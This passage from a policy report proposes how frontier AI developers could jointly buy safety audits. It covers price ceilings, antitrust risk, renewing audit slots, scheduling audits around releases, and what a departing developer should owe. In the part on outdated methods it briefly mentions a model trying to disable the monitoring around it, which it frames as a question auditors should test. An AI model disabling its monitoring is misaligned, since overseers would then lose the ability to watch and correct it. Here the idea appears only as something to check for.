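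Developers would have even more power if they controlled the pool's manager. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body would be an obvious candidate to run a pool because its members would be the main buyers, but those members could then influence the price, the choice of auditors and the definition of a good audit.

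Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He was objecting to their influence over safety rules and did not mention audit prices, but a joint purchase of audits run by the same companies would strengthen his case.

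The pool could answer part of this criticism by admitting smaller developers on easier terms. Suppose five large developers are paying $2.2 million per audit and a small one wants to join. If it pays only the added cost of its two audits, $1 million each, the others still pay $2.2 million per audit and lose nothing, provided the teams have two free slots. The small developer gets two audits for $2 million a year instead of $4 million. The rules would need a clear definition of "small", perhaps based on computing spending, or every member would claim the discount.

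Competition law could also be an obstacle. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that their plan to assign evaluators centrally would require fixed prices, which regulators or developers could impose. They added that American antitrust law also applies to nonprofits, but suggested that an exception might be possible. A voluntary pool would probably be legally safer if the manager negotiated prices alone and developers never discussed with each other whether to stay in the pool. Developers that jointly threatened to leave unless the price fell would look much more like a cartel.

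Auditors also have some bargaining power while they are scarce, and those that know the ceiling may charge close to it, as Section 4 explained. The manager could keep the ceiling secret, but six companies would know it and one would probably reveal it. Inspecting the auditors' costs would be more reliable.

### Outdated methods

A three-year order gives auditors time to recover their training costs, but a test that is useful in the first year may be worthless by the third. So the pool should order auditors' time instead of particular tests, and specify the questions they have to answer, such as whether a developer's monitoring would detect a model that tried to disable it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope of an audit when they discover something unexpected.

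An order that leaves the methods open is harder to enforce, because the buyer can't just check that the auditor ran the agreed tests. Delaney sees a similar problem with prizes for AI safety research. He doubts that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests that a panel of researchers could judge the entries instead. An audit pool could have a small panel approve the plan for each slot shortly before the work began. Auditors would then have a secure income for three years and still use methods chosen no more than a few months earlier.

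The manager could also renew four of the twelve slots each year instead of all twelve every third year. If a much better auditor appeared, it could win a third of the work at the next renewal. The established teams would have less security than under a single three-year contract, but they would always know most of the next year's workload.

New auditors would still need a way to prove themselves. Frontier, the carbon-removal buyer in Section 7, makes small prepayments to new companies because it does not think it has seen every promising approach yet (*Request for prepurchase proposals*, 2024). An audit pool could similarly reserve two of its twelve slots for new teams or untested methods. Some of these audits would be poor, so the manager should send new teams only to developers that an experienced team would also visit that year.

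### Crowded release dates

Two teams can audit only two developers at a time. If all six released important models in the same month, the last two reports would arrive 24 weeks after the first audits began. Few developers would wait that long, so the public would use some of the models for months before their audits finished.

Auditing all six at once would take six teams. The pool's fixed costs would rise to $32 million a year, and each audit would cost about $3.7 million, which is above the ceiling. With just one extra team, each audit would cost $2.4 million, and the last reports would arrive after 16 weeks instead of 24. But the pool would then need at least nine audits a year to stay within the ceiling, which means five developers instead of three, so it would be more likely to collapse if developers left.

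Better scheduling costs less. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining slow-changing matters, such as security and management, once or twice a year, and doing separate reviews when a company releases a model. Each developer could use one of its two slots for a company-wide review in a quiet month and the other for a release. Developers would have to tell the manager their release dates confidentially in advance.

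When several releases coincided, each team could spend three weeks on one model, move on to the next and return later for the other five weeks. All six developers would have preliminary findings within nine weeks. The auditors would know less about each model at that point and should say so in their reports. They should start with the model that seems most dangerous, even if another developer booked first.

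### Whether a developer that leaves should still owe an audit

A developer that leaves the pool should still owe an audit unless it has stopped developing and running frontier models. The price ceiling is meant to protect developers from excessive prices, and a high audit price does not make a model safer. If leaving also cancelled the audit, the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

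The simplest rule would let the developer buy an equivalent audit elsewhere within a year. But the developer should not choose the auditor, or it could leave the pool just to hire a more agreeable one. The pool's manager or a regulator could assign the auditor. Because the auditor would know that the developer had no choice, the rule would also have to limit the fee to the auditor's inspected costs plus a modest profit.

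This would not help if a general shortage had pushed the price above the ceiling, since the developer would find no cheaper audit elsewhere. In that case, the developer could have an AAL-1 audit immediately, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and postpone the full audit for up to a year, which would give auditors time to train more people. After that, it would have to pay the market price, because otherwise a shortage lasting several years would become a permanent exemption.

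A voluntary pool could not enforce any of this against a developer that refused to let auditors in. But it could use the two slots the developer had given up to test that developer's public models, as suggested in Section 6 for companies outside a fund. The exit fee would already have covered the fixed costs, so each test would cost the pool at most $1 million.

Only a law could guarantee a full audit. From 2028, a large developer that left the pool would still need a yearly audit under the Illinois Act, but it could choose and pay the auditor itself. Illinois could close this gap by requiring any developer that leaves a recognised pool to accept an assigned auditor for the next two years.
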